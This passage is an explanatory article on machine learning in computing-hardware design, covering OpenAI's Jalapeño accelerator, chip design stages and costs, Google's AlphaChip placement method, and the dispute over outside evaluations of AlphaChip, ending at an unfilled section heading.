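# Machine learning in the design of computing hardware, from chip layout to quantum error decoding

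## How are computers designed, and where does machine learning come in?

In machine learning, programs improve at a task from examples or by trial and error, without a person writing out the rules. Over the past decade, engineers have begun to use it to design computing hardware. It helps arrange the parts of ordinary chips and rewrite their circuits. In quantum computers, it helps tune the machine and interpret its errors.

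Some of the chips that AI helps to design also run AI. OpenAI used its own models while developing Jalapeño, a chip for running those models. When it announced the chip, OpenAI (2026) described a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models, and the revenue from those models pays for the next round of infrastructure. How much AI helps in designing hardware, and whether that help compounds, depends largely on where in the process the help arrives, because a chip takes years to make and circuit design fills only part of that time.

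### From specification to netlist

Jalapeño is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. It does inference, which means running models that are already trained. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, a name for a manufacturing generation that no longer measures any part of the chip. Its compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, is about as large as the maximum area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres. Engineers couldn't draw such a chip by hand, so they rely on electronic design automation (EDA), software that turns a circuit description into a manufacturable layout and checks it. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the EDA market.

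A project starts with a specification, in which the team decides what the chip is for and sets targets for power, performance and area (PPA). Designers constantly trade these off, because a faster circuit tends to be larger and to use more power. OpenAI aimed for performance per watt because it runs out of data-centre power before it runs out of money or floor space, as Shan, Xie and Nanos explain in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026).

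Engineers next choose the architecture, which covers how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how data travels between the two. OpenAI chose one chip for both reading a user's prompt and writing the answer, rather than a separate chip for each, because the balance between the two jobs shifts over time and a fixed split would leave hardware idle. Engineers compare such options in simulation, and each simulated design gets a PPA score. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), AI is already speeding up this step, for instance through a Synopsys tool called DSO.ai.

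Engineers then write the design in register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle. A register is a small memory on the chip. One line of RTL might add the contents of registers A and B and put the result in register C on the next cycle, without specifying which transistors do the adding. In a typical large chip, only 20 to 30% of the RTL is new in-house work, according to Wong and colleagues. The rest consists of licensed blocks such as memory controllers. Language models can write and revise RTL much as they do other code.

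Verification, or checking that the RTL does what the specification requires, takes more labour than any other step. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of project effort, while the 604 participants in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported that it takes roughly half of project time. Engineers simulate the design on millions of randomly generated inputs, and a full round of simulation can use thousands of processor core-hours. For selected parts they also use formal tools, which either prove that a property holds for every possible input or produce a counterexample. Once the tests have covered enough of the design's behaviour, the team freezes the RTL. OpenAI's engineers told the Hot Chips conference that they were still making major changes on the day of their freeze (ServeTheHome, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

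Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of the chip's components and the wires that connect them. Most of the components are standard cells, which are tiny ready-made logic gates, and a chip has millions of them. The manufacturer supplies a library of these cells. Libraries for the newest processes have tens of thousands of entries because the same gate comes in faster, smaller and lower-power versions. After synthesis, a separate program proves that the netlist and the RTL compute the same thing. This proof is useful for machine learning because it lets engineers accept a strange-looking circuit without trusting the person or program that produced it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had optimised some of the circuits in Jalapeño.

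### From layout to working chips

Physical design determines where every component goes. In floorplanning, engineers position the large blocks, including macros, which are prebuilt blocks such as memories. A macro can be thousands of times larger than a standard cell. Placement then assigns positions to the standard cells, which sit in rows. Routing draws the wires, in as many as 19 layers of metal for a high-performance AI processor. The steps overlap, and teams repeat them many times because crowded wires may force them to move cells, or even macros.

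Timing checks show whether the layout can run at the intended speed. A signal has to leave one register, pass through the gates in between and reach the next register before the next clock tick. At 5 gigahertz that allows 0.2 nanoseconds, and the slowest path on the chip limits the clock speed. On advanced processes, wires add more delay than gates, which is why the positions of components matter so much. Other programs check that the layout matches the netlist and obeys the factory's rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages.

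Tape-out is when the team hands the finished design to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils that project each layer onto silicon, and an advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars. The first samples come back two to four months later. Wafers cost far less than masks. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at $30,000, 50% more than a 3-nanometre one, as SemiMedia reported in *IBS* (2023). That implies about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer like Jalapeño's, which has room for about sixty dies of Jalapeño's size.

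The samples often fall short. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a post introducing the Siemens survey, Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, wrote that only 5% of respondents on chip projects had reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. He told Semiconductor Engineering for *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the rate had historically been around 30%. Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so the older figure is only roughly comparable. Jalapeño's first version, A0, could run large language models in the laboratory, but by August 2026 OpenAI had a revised version, B0, in the factory, with roughly 25% better performance per watt. Such a revision usually means another round of design and verification and a new set of masks.

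### What a chip costs in time and money

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* compares this with the two to three years that a leading-edge chip usually needs, but those years are counted from the first concept. According to ServeTheHome, the nine months began with the first RTL, and the architecture concept dates from late 2024. Tape-out came in November 2025, so the comparable figure is about a year. Shan and colleagues count from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 and get 16 months. All of these are fast, but they differ because chip design has no agreed starting point, and without one it is hard to judge a claim that AI shortened the process.

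The accounts of what happened next are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's timeline has its coding model Codex running on the chip in early 2026, but Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that the team had worked with actual silicon for only three months. The accounts are more consistent about the future. OpenAI plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the currently scheduled output at the end of 2027.

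The evidence on cost is weaker. OpenAI did not give a design cost in either of its announcements about the chip, and the usual source for industry-wide costs is again IBS. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* gives IBS's estimates as up to $590 million for a 3-nanometre design, up to $416 million at 5 nanometres and up to about $40 million at 28. In 2018 IBS had estimated $542.2 million for a 5-nanometre chip, and Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* objects that if this were true, only two or three such chips would exist.

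IBS estimated that designing a large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. The remaining $257 million, or 35%, covers everything else, including architecture and layout. A tool that made layout free would therefore cut the total by less than about 35%, although a better layout also benefits every chip later made from the design.

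Automation was saving far larger sums before machine learning arrived. *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*, an article in Semiconductor Engineering, cites an estimate that a consumer chip that cost about $40 million to design in 2011 would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances in electronic design automation between 1993 and 2009. The article's author works for Cadence, which sells such software, but even a much smaller saving would make the existing tools a demanding baseline for any new method. More automation is still needed. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the effort needed to design a new chip grows by a quarter each year and doubles in a little over three years.

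### Why layout suits a learning system

A small floorplanning problem might have 30 macros to place on a grid of 30 by 30 positions. The first macro can go in any of 900 places, the second in 899, and so on, which gives about 10<sup>88</sup> arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (around 10<sup>80</sup>). Many of these arrangements are useless because blocks would overlap, but no computer could try the rest one by one, and real chips add millions of standard cells. Engineers also can't position each block separately, because moving a single memory changes the best position for everything connected to it.

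Judging an arrangement properly is slow as well. Designers have to place the cells, route the wires and run the timing checks, which takes hours and sometimes days for a large block. They therefore use faster measures, mainly wirelength, the estimated total length of a layout's connections. A common way to estimate the length of one connection is to draw the smallest rectangle around the points it must join and add the rectangle's width to its height. For points at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. A computer can add up the estimates for every connection in a fraction of a second.

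Machine learning suits this problem because each attempt gets a numerical score, a program can make a great many attempts, and a failed attempt does almost no harm. But the score is only a stand-in, so a layout with short wires may still be too slow or impossible to route, and only the time-consuming checks will reveal it.

Reinforcement learning trains a program through such scores. The program, or agent, takes the current state of a task as input and picks an action. After one or more actions it receives a number, the reward. Its early choices are close to random, but training makes choices that led to higher rewards more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands or millions of attempts, the agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Nobody has to supply a correct answer. In floorplanning, the state is the half-filled chip, the action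 is the position of the next macro, and the reward can be the negative of the wirelength, so that shorter wiring scores higher. Google's AlphaChip works along these lines. An agent improves only on what the reward measures, so if the reward leaves out timing, the agent is not trained to improve it.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, such as small superconducting circuits or single trapped atoms, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. It needs ordinary computers to control the microwave or laser pulses that act on the qubits. The right strength, frequency and duration of these pulses differ from one qubit to the next and drift over time, so the pulses have to be retuned repeatedly. Retuning is again a search with a score, because the machine can run a short test sequence and count how often the result is wrong.

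Even well-tuned qubits make errors far too often for long calculations. Engineers therefore encode one logical qubit in many physical ones and repeatedly take check measurements, which show where errors may have occurred without revealing the stored data. The pattern of results is called the syndrome, and a classical algorithm called the decoder uses it to infer which error to correct. In superconducting machines, a new round of results arrives about every microsecond, so the decoder has to be accurate and very fast. Neural networks can learn to decode syndromes by training on simulated or recorded errors.

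### The feedback loop

The chip technology feedback loop is the cycle in which AI designs better chips, the chips run more or better AI, and that AI designs the next chips. One turn of the cycle lasts from the first design decisions until enough of the new chips are in use to affect the AI that helps with the next design.

For Jalapeño, a full turn of the loop, from the first hires to the bulk of production, will take more than three years, and the celebrated nine months are a small part of it. The chip's only role in the loop is to run models. It is not meant for training them, and for that OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Companies can shorten the wait between turns by overlapping them. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*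 (2026), the second generation was already deep in development in August 2026, before the first had entered service, and a third was taking shape.

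## How does Google's AlphaChip lay out a chip?

AlphaChip is a reinforcement-learning system that chooses positions for the macros in one block of a chip. A block is a module such as a memory controller, and a large chip has dozens of them. In Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its AI accelerators, one block can contain more than a hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini developed the method with colleagues at Google and released a first account of it in 2020. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) gave the full description in Nature, and Google named the system AlphaChip in 2024.

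Before AlphaChip, Google's engineers positioned the macros by hand, waited up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate the result, then repeated the process, often for months. AlphaChip treats the task like a board game. It starts with an empty grid, places one macro per move and receives a score after placing the last one.

### Turning the netlist into numbers

A netlist is close to a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), with the components as nodes and the wires as edges. Millions of nodes would slow the process down, so a standard program first groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters, with as few wires as possible between clusters. Macros stay separate. Two nodes get an edge only if a signal passes through at most four registers on its way between them. The edge has a weight of 1 if there are no registers in between, and the weight halves with each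 register.

A graph neural network then turns the graph into lists of numbers. It starts by compressing each node's type, size and position into a list of 32 numbers, and then repeats two updates:

e<sub>ij</sub> = f(v<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>, w<sub>ij</sub>)

v<sub>i</sub> = g(average of e<sub>ij</sub> over all neighbours j)

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the list for node i, e<sub>ij</sub> is the list for the edge between nodes i and j, and w<sub>ij</sub> is a single number for the connection. Both f and g are small neural networks, and f takes in 32 + 32 + 1 = 65 numbers and returns 32. After one round of updates, a memory's list reflects the parts wired directly to it, and after k rounds it reflects parts up to k connections away. Mirhoseini and colleagues noticed that the trained agent tends to put macros on the same data path close together. They suggest this is because such macros end up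 with similar lists, which lead the agent to similar choices.

The team first trained this network on an easier task, predicting a layout's score. They used 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks. Then they removed the layer that made the prediction and used the rest as the front end of the agent. They reasoned that a network able to score layouts of an unfamiliar chip must have learned features that matter on any chip.

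### Placing the macros one at a time

AlphaChip places the largest macros first, because they might not fit later. The grid can have up to 128 rows and 128 columns, though the 2021 experiments used about 30 of each on average. For each macro, a policy network takes in a summary of the partly filled block, the macro's list of numbers, and general facts about the block and the manufacturing process. The network gives every cell of the grid a probability. A filter then removes the cells where the macro would overlap another or fill more than 60% of the space in any cell, and the program picks one of the remaining cells at random, weighted by their probabilities.

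Once all the macros are in place, a separate routine that uses no machine learning places the clusters of standard cells. It treats each connection as a spring that pulls harder the further apart its ends are, adds a force that pushes overlapping parts apart, and moves the clusters in small steps in the direction of the net force. This gives a rough layout that the program can score.

The clusters' positions are temporary. Once the agent finishes, engineers freeze the macros, and a commercial tool places the individual standard cells from scratch. Only AlphaChip's macro positions therefore remain in the final chip, although they largely determine where the cells can go.

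### The reward

Every move except the last earns a reward of zero. After the last one, the agent receives

R = −(wirelength) − a × (congestion) − b × (density)

and in the 2021 paper both a and b are 0.01. Wirelength is the half-perimeter estimate introduced earlier. For pins at (1,1), (4,2) and (2,5), the rectangle is 3 by 4 and the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. If the agent moves a macro so that the last pin sits at (2,3), the rectangle shrinks to 3 by 2 and the estimate falls to 5. The published formula adds 1 to each side of the rectangle, which turns 7 and 5 into 9 and 7 and leaves the difference unchanged. It also includes a correction that grows with the number of pins, because the half-perimeter tends to be too short for wires that join many points.

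The program estimates congestion by drawing a simple route for every wire, calculating how much of each grid cell's wiring capacity the routes use, and averaging the result over the most crowded tenth of the cells. Density measures how tightly the components are packed.

Because of the weights, the reward depends mostly on wirelength. In eight runs on Ariane, an open-source processor, the average scores were 0.1198 for wirelength, 0.9718 for congestion and 0.5729 for density. After weighting, the reward is −0.1198 − 0.0097 − 0.0057, or about −0.135, and wirelength makes up almost nine-tenths of it. Cutting wirelength by 0.8% improves the reward about as much as cutting congestion by 10%.

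Since the only score comes at the end, the agent has to work out which of its moves deserve credit. A second network, the value network, estimates the final reward from a half-finished layout. If the layout turns out better than this estimate, training raises the probability of the moves that led to it, and if it turns out worse, training lowers it. The training method, called proximal policy optimisation, limits how far a single update can go. It maximises the average of

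min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where A is how much better the result was than expected, r is a move's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. If the agent used to choose a cell 10% of the time and the result was good, it gains nothing in that update by going above 12%. This keeps one lucky layout from distorting the whole policy.

### Why wirelength is only a proxy

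Ideally, the reward would be the power, performance and area (PPA) that a full set of commercial tools reports. But the agent needs tens of thousands of scored layouts to learn, and at 72 hours each, scoring 10,000 one after another would take 82 years. Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted a score they could compute in a few milliseconds. Wirelength is a sensible choice because signals take more time and energy to cross longer wires.

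But wirelength adds up every wire, including those with plenty of time to spare, while only the slowest path limits the clock. When the team varied the weight on congestion in a test on one TPU block, the layout with the least wire did not have the best timing. With a weight of 0.01, the finished block had 48.2 metres of wire, and its slowest path missed its deadline by 163 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). With a weight of 1, the block had 10% more wire, but its slowest path missed by only 118 picoseconds. The total time by which paths missed their deadlines was lowest with a weight of 0.1, at 12 nanoseconds, compared with 23 at 0.01 and 35 at 1.

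Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, who are outside researchers, checked how well AlphaChip's score predicts the final results on one older 45-nanometre design. The combined score had a correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) of 0.26 with the length of the finished wiring, 0.20 with the slowest path and 0.05 with power. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean accept that the correlation is weak but note that it is positive for everything except area, which they treat as a fixed limit. They argue that machine learning often works with weak proxies and that the score's weights need adjusting for such an old process. They also object that the check left out layouts with scores above 0.9, which were most of the group's own results. One design can't settle how well the score works on modern chips, but a better score is weak evidence of a better chip until the full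 tools have confirmed it.

### Practice on earlier blocks

Older placement programs start from scratch on every new block. AlphaChip can first train on other blocks, which is called pre-training. For the main results, Google trained the agent on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then let it adapt to each new block for up to six more hours (fine-tuning). The pre-trained agent can also place a new block in under a second without fine-tuning, though the result is usually worse.

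Pre-training makes the agent much faster. On Ariane, an agent that started from scratch needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained agent reached in six. When the team increased the number of pre-training blocks from 2 to 5 and then to 20, the layouts for an unseen block improved at every stage of fine-tuning. The agent trained on only two blocks soon began to memorise them and got worse at new ones. One thing that carries over from pre-training is the habit of leaving an open area in the middle of the block for the standard cells and putting the macros around it, which shortens the wires. An agent that starts from scratch takes many hours to learn this.

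Goldie and colleagues therefore regard pre-training as the method's main advantage. They compare testing AlphaChip without it to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game. The evidence that pre-training saves time is stronger than the evidence that it improves the final layout. Goldie (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, reports a longer run on another TPU block in which the agents with and without pre-training reached comparable quality after roughly 60 hours. Goldie argues that a chip team has no use for gains that take several days to appear. Teams redo their layouts whenever the circuit changes and have dozens of blocks to lay out, so 60 hours matters even though a chip takes a year or more to design. *Circuit Training*, a set of Google slides by Guadarrama, lists fast rework after such changes among the method's main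 benefits.

Google released AlphaChip's code in 2022 and a pre-trained version of the agent in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, the released agent was pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and Google advises other users to pre-train on their own blocks. An outside team without earlier designs of its own would therefore have trouble getting the full benefit.

### What Google reported in 2021

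Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, in under six hours, their method produced layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. They tested it on five TPU blocks it hadn't been trained on. The human layouts were the production designs of the previous TPU, which its engineers had refined over several months. For both sets of layouts, a commercial tool placed the standard cells and made a rough initial plan of the wiring. The table lists the human result before AlphaChip's, and lower is better for every metric.

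| Block | Slowest path's miss (picoseconds) | Power (watts) | Wirelength (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 → 84 | 3.74 → 3.59 | 51.12 → 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 → 59 | 3.56 → 3.13 | 62.92 → 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 → 11 | 1.42 → 1.38 | 20.74 → 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 → 52 | 2.17 → 2.21 | 29.16 → 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 → 68 | 3.23 → 3.28 | 37.99 → 36.59 |

AlphaChip's layouts did better than the human ones on the slowest path in all five blocks, but the sum of all missed deadlines was worse in three. They used less power in three blocks and less than 2% more in the other two. Total power was 3.8% lower, but most of the saving came from block 2, which was also 16% smaller in area. The other four blocks together used about 1% less power. Most of these results are comparable to the human ones, and only block 2 is clearly better. The human figures came from the TPU team, which may have used a slightly different version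 of the software.

The six hours also leave out the 48 hours of pre-training and everything after the coarse wiring plan, including detailed routing and the final timing work, which Google sent to an outside company. In production, the whole placement run at first took eight hours on average because the team added a step that flipped and shifted macros to improve the result. They later replaced this step with one that takes a few minutes.

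Google also compared AlphaChip with other software. RePlAce, then the leading academic program, ran in under an hour on one processor, but its layouts for three of the five blocks exceeded the timing or congestion limits that Google considered workable. Simulated annealing, a classical search method that makes random changes and accepts those that worsen the layout less and less often, ran for 18 hours and produced layouts with 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's.

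In May 2020, Google also tested AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks against human experts and two commercial tools. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties. It produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Licence terms stopped Google from publishing a detailed comparison. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) traces the long dispute over whether the baselines in these tests were strong enough.

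### From test blocks to production chips

Google's chip engineers were slow to trust the method. On the TPU v4, they found the layouts' unusual shapes worrying and sent only one of them for detailed routing, along with their own version of the same block. AlphaChip's layout met all the requirements, with slightly better figures than the human one. From the next generation on, AlphaChip's layouts went into the finished chips. Goldie gives these figures, in which the wirelength reductions are averages against layouts by Google's own experts:

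| TPU | Tape-out | Blocks placed by AlphaChip | Reduction in wirelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| v5p | September 2021 | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |

Guadarrama's slides include a fuller result for the TPU v5. Google tried the method on 37 blocks, and the layouts were better than the human experts' on 26, equal on 7 and worse on 4. The averages in the table may cover only the blocks where engineers chose AlphaChip's layout, which would leave out the cases where humans won. The counts also don't show what share of each chip's layout AlphaChip did, because the total number of blocks isn't given.

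The method has spread beyond TPUs. In 2024, Google used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, its general-purpose data-centre processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports, without figures, that the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek extended the method to speed up the development of its most advanced chips and improved their power, performance and area. In the same article, MediaTek describes combining the method with the industry's best existing practices, so any gain would be hard to attribute to AlphaChip alone. Goldie credits AlphaChip with saving Google thousands of hours of work and hundreds of millions of dollars. The dollar figure includes the value of what Google could have done with the time and money instead, and outsiders can't check that value.

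In the Google post *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* (November 2025), Marini confirms that AlphaChip produced layouts for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. Marini counts three TPU generations with AlphaChip layouts and Goldie counts four, apparently because Goldie treats the v5e and v5p separately. Google published block counts and wirelength figures for earlier TPUs but has not done so for Ironwood.

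Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models, in April 2026. Neither Vahdat's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, nor Gupta and Mugazambi's (2026) technical account, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, mentions AlphaChip. This is only weak evidence that Google has stopped using the method, since launch posts tend to focus on what customers will notice, but Ironwood appears to be the latest TPU that Google has publicly linked to AlphaChip.

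None of these figures measures the effect on a whole chip's speed or power. Google DeepMind says that AlphaChip has led to "higher-performance chips" but doesn't say by how much. Marini says that Ironwood delivers more than four times the performance per chip of Trillium, but doesn't attribute any of that gain to layout. For the eighth generation, Google's engineers attribute gains of up to two times in performance per watt, and up to 2.7 times in training performance per dollar, to changes such as more on-chip memory, lower-precision arithmetic and faster links between chips. A 6% cut in the wirelength of some blocks is likely to be a small part of improvements that large. The 2021 results suggest a power saving of about 1% on a typical block and 12% on an exceptional one, but those figures are from before detailed routing and cover only the blocks themselves.

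## Is AlphaChip better than the methods chip designers already had?

AlphaChip is probably not better than the older methods, judging by the tests outsiders have been able to run. Since 2022, researchers inside and outside Google have compared it with those methods, and it has usually done worse. Its creators replied that the largest of these tests had severely weakened their method. The testers then repeated the work, taking most of the complaints into account, and got much the same ranking. Google's own chips are a separate case, because the company reports good results on them but keeps the designs private.

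### A dissenting study inside Google

The first challenge came from Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, who worked with colleagues and outside specialists on *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, a manuscript that became public in March 2022. A reference list from TILOS, an AI research institute, names six authors, including Chatterjee and Igor Markov, a former University of Michigan professor who had co-written a textbook on chip layout. They argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak versions of competing methods.

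The two rival methods were simulated annealing and RePlAce. Google's version of simulated annealing could swap, shift and mirror macros. The new version could also move and shuffle them, and it started from a sensible layout. RePlAce, an academic program, models components as electric charges that push each other apart. Google had run it on clusters of standard cells, although RePlAce's designers meant it to place the cells individually, as Markov (2024) explains in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

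The team tested 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits from a 2004 test suite, and gave AlphaChip and simulated annealing equal computing resources. It had no human layouts for comparison. Markov puts AlphaChip's wirelength deficit on the public circuits at about 20%. On one of them, AlphaChip needed 60% more wire than RePlAce (44.1 against 27.5 in the test's units). AlphaChip puts the centre of each macro at the centre of a grid cell, which spreads out the macros and lengthens the wires on a circuit with many small macros.

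The results on the TPU blocks are harder to establish. Markov writes that pre-training made little difference to them. In court papers, Chatterjee said the results were "decidedly mixed" when the methods were compared on equal terms, according to Communications of the ACM (2023). Google refused to approve the manuscript for publication. Goldie and colleagues report that an internal committee found in February 2022 that its data didn't support its claims. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved simulated annealing. Outsiders don't have the TPU blocks, so they can't tell which side ran AlphaChip properly.

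Outsiders can rerun the tests on the IBM circuits, but these circuits are more than 20 years old. Markov argues that their age doesn't matter for wirelength. If a new manufacturing process shrinks every coordinate by the same factor, it shrinks every wire estimate by that factor too, so the layout with the lower wirelength still has the lower wirelength. This is right for wirelength but doesn't apply to congestion or timing, which depend on how the factory makes the wires.

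### The San Diego evaluation of 2023

Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng lead a chip-layout group at the University of California San Diego. Kahng had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary to accompany it. Google released AlphaChip's code in January 2022 without the simulated annealing program. The code that calculates the score and the code that places the clusters of standard cells came only in compiled form. The group spent about a year working out what the compiled code did, with help from Google engineers. It wrote its own simulated annealing program from the description in *Stronger Baselines*.

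In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues compared AlphaChip with human experts, simulated annealing, RePlAce and Cadence's Concurrent Macro Placer, a commercial tool that positions macros and standard cells at the same time. They used the IBM circuits and three open-source designs, each in a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre process: the Ariane processor (133 macros), the four-core BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324).

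AlphaChip used eight graphics processors (GPUs) and 26 collectors, the programs that generate layouts and return their scores for training. Simulated annealing ran 320 parallel searches for 12.5 hours. The group concluded that human experts and simulated annealing beat AlphaChip in most cases. Markov ranks the Cadence tool first, simulated annealing second and AlphaChip third.

Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who has compared placement programs for more than 20 years, combined the group's figures with older results. Compared with RePlAce, AlphaChip needed 35% more wire and simulated annealing needed 17% more, averaged over 18 chips, according to *Updates Spark Uproar* in Communications of the ACM. The article also gives Markov's comparison of running times from the San Diego data, with AlphaChip taking about 32 hours, simulated annealing 12.5 hours and Cadence three minutes.

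### Markov's meta-analysis

Markov's 2024 article cross-checks *Stronger Baselines* against the San Diego results, without new experiments, and concludes that AlphaChip lags behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and is slower. Markov also questions the original evidence, because Google's main table covered five blocks, which may be too few given how noisy timing results are. In the San Diego data for Ariane, the total of missed deadlines varied between runs by more than half its average.

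AlphaChip's results can vary widely between runs. The San Diego group later ran it nine times, without pre-training, on a 7-nanometre version of the Ariane processor. The total time by which signals missed their deadlines ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, and the timing of the slowest path had a standard deviation of about 30 picoseconds. In Google's 2021 table, AlphaChip beat human experts on the slowest path by 6 to 52 picoseconds. A pre-trained agent on a TPU block may vary less, but one layout per block isn't enough to tell a small gain from luck.

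Markov relies heavily on the agreement between two teams that were less separate than the article implies. The article doesn't mention that Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*. Goldie and colleagues add that Markov was a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing software. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), an earlier version of the article, did disclose that Kahng had supervised Markov's doctorate. RePlAce, one of the baselines, came from Cheng and Kahng's laboratory. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published the article, has since attached an expression of concern to it and is investigating the article's disclosures.

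These ties don't make the numbers wrong. The San Diego group published its code, and several outsiders, including Sung-Kyu Lim and Stephan Held, have replicated its simulated annealing results. But most of the evidence against AlphaChip comes from the San Diego work, with partial support from *Stronger Baselines*.

### The rerun

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean published their reply to the critics in November 2024. The San Diego group answered with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. This time the group used the pre-trained agent that Google had released in 2024. It tested nine cases, made up of the three open-source designs in 45-, 12- and 7-nanometre versions. It also tested a 7-nanometre Ariane that Google had published, and versions two and four times its size.

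The group strengthened simulated annealing too. Each of 80 parallel searches makes random changes to a layout and keeps every change that lowers the cost, which is AlphaChip's score with the sign reversed. It accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>. T starts at 0.005, so at first a search accepts a cost increase of 0.005 with 37% probability. T then falls until the search almost never accepts a worse layout. Nine times during the run, the program replaces the other searches' layouts with copies of the eight best, and all 80 continue. The run takes under 12 hours on one server.

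AlphaChip ran for 36 to 113 hours on eight GPUs and 256 collectors. For every method, the same Cadence software then placed the standard cells, routed the wires and made the final timing repairs. The table gives the total length of the finished wiring, scaled so that the pre-trained AlphaChip's result is 100. Shorter wiring is better.

| Design and process | Simulated annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human expert |
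|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 80 | 103 | 81 | 94 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 87 | 81 | 70 | 78 |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 102 | 101 | 91 | 96 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 89 | 102 | 84 | 104 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 87 | 75 | 66 | 71 |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | 102 | 98 | 86 | 93 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 87 | 90 | 83 | 116 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 82 | 76 | 69 | 73 |
| MemPool Group, 7 nm | 99 | 96 | 85 | 90 |

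The Cadence tool used less wire than AlphaChip in all nine cases, by about 20% on average. Simulated annealing and the human experts each used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of the nine. The experts, from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and San Diego, spent less than 12 hours on each design.

The timing results were less one-sided. According to the paper's table, AlphaChip missed timing deadlines by a smaller total than simulated annealing in five cases (six according to its text) and than Cadence in three. Power differed little, with the Cadence layouts using between 2% more and 8% less than AlphaChip's.

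AlphaChip used 21,507 processor-hours on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, compared with 896 for simulated annealing and 2.6 for Cadence, if one GPU counts as ten ordinary processors. At the cloud prices the group quotes, that is roughly $2,100 for AlphaChip and $36 for simulated annealing. Both sums are trivial next to the cost of designing a chip. The difference in time matters more, since AlphaChip took 64 hours and Cadence took 20 minutes.

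On Google's Ariane design, simulated annealing beat AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own objective, scoring 0.750 against 0.761 (lower is better), and used 14% less wire. On the largest version of the design, which has 532 macros, AlphaChip ran for 189 hours. Simulated annealing used 12% less wire than AlphaChip after 10 hours, and Cadence's tool used 22% less after five minutes. These wirelengths are estimates because Google's file lacks the information needed for timing and full routing.

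### How the authors' objections held up

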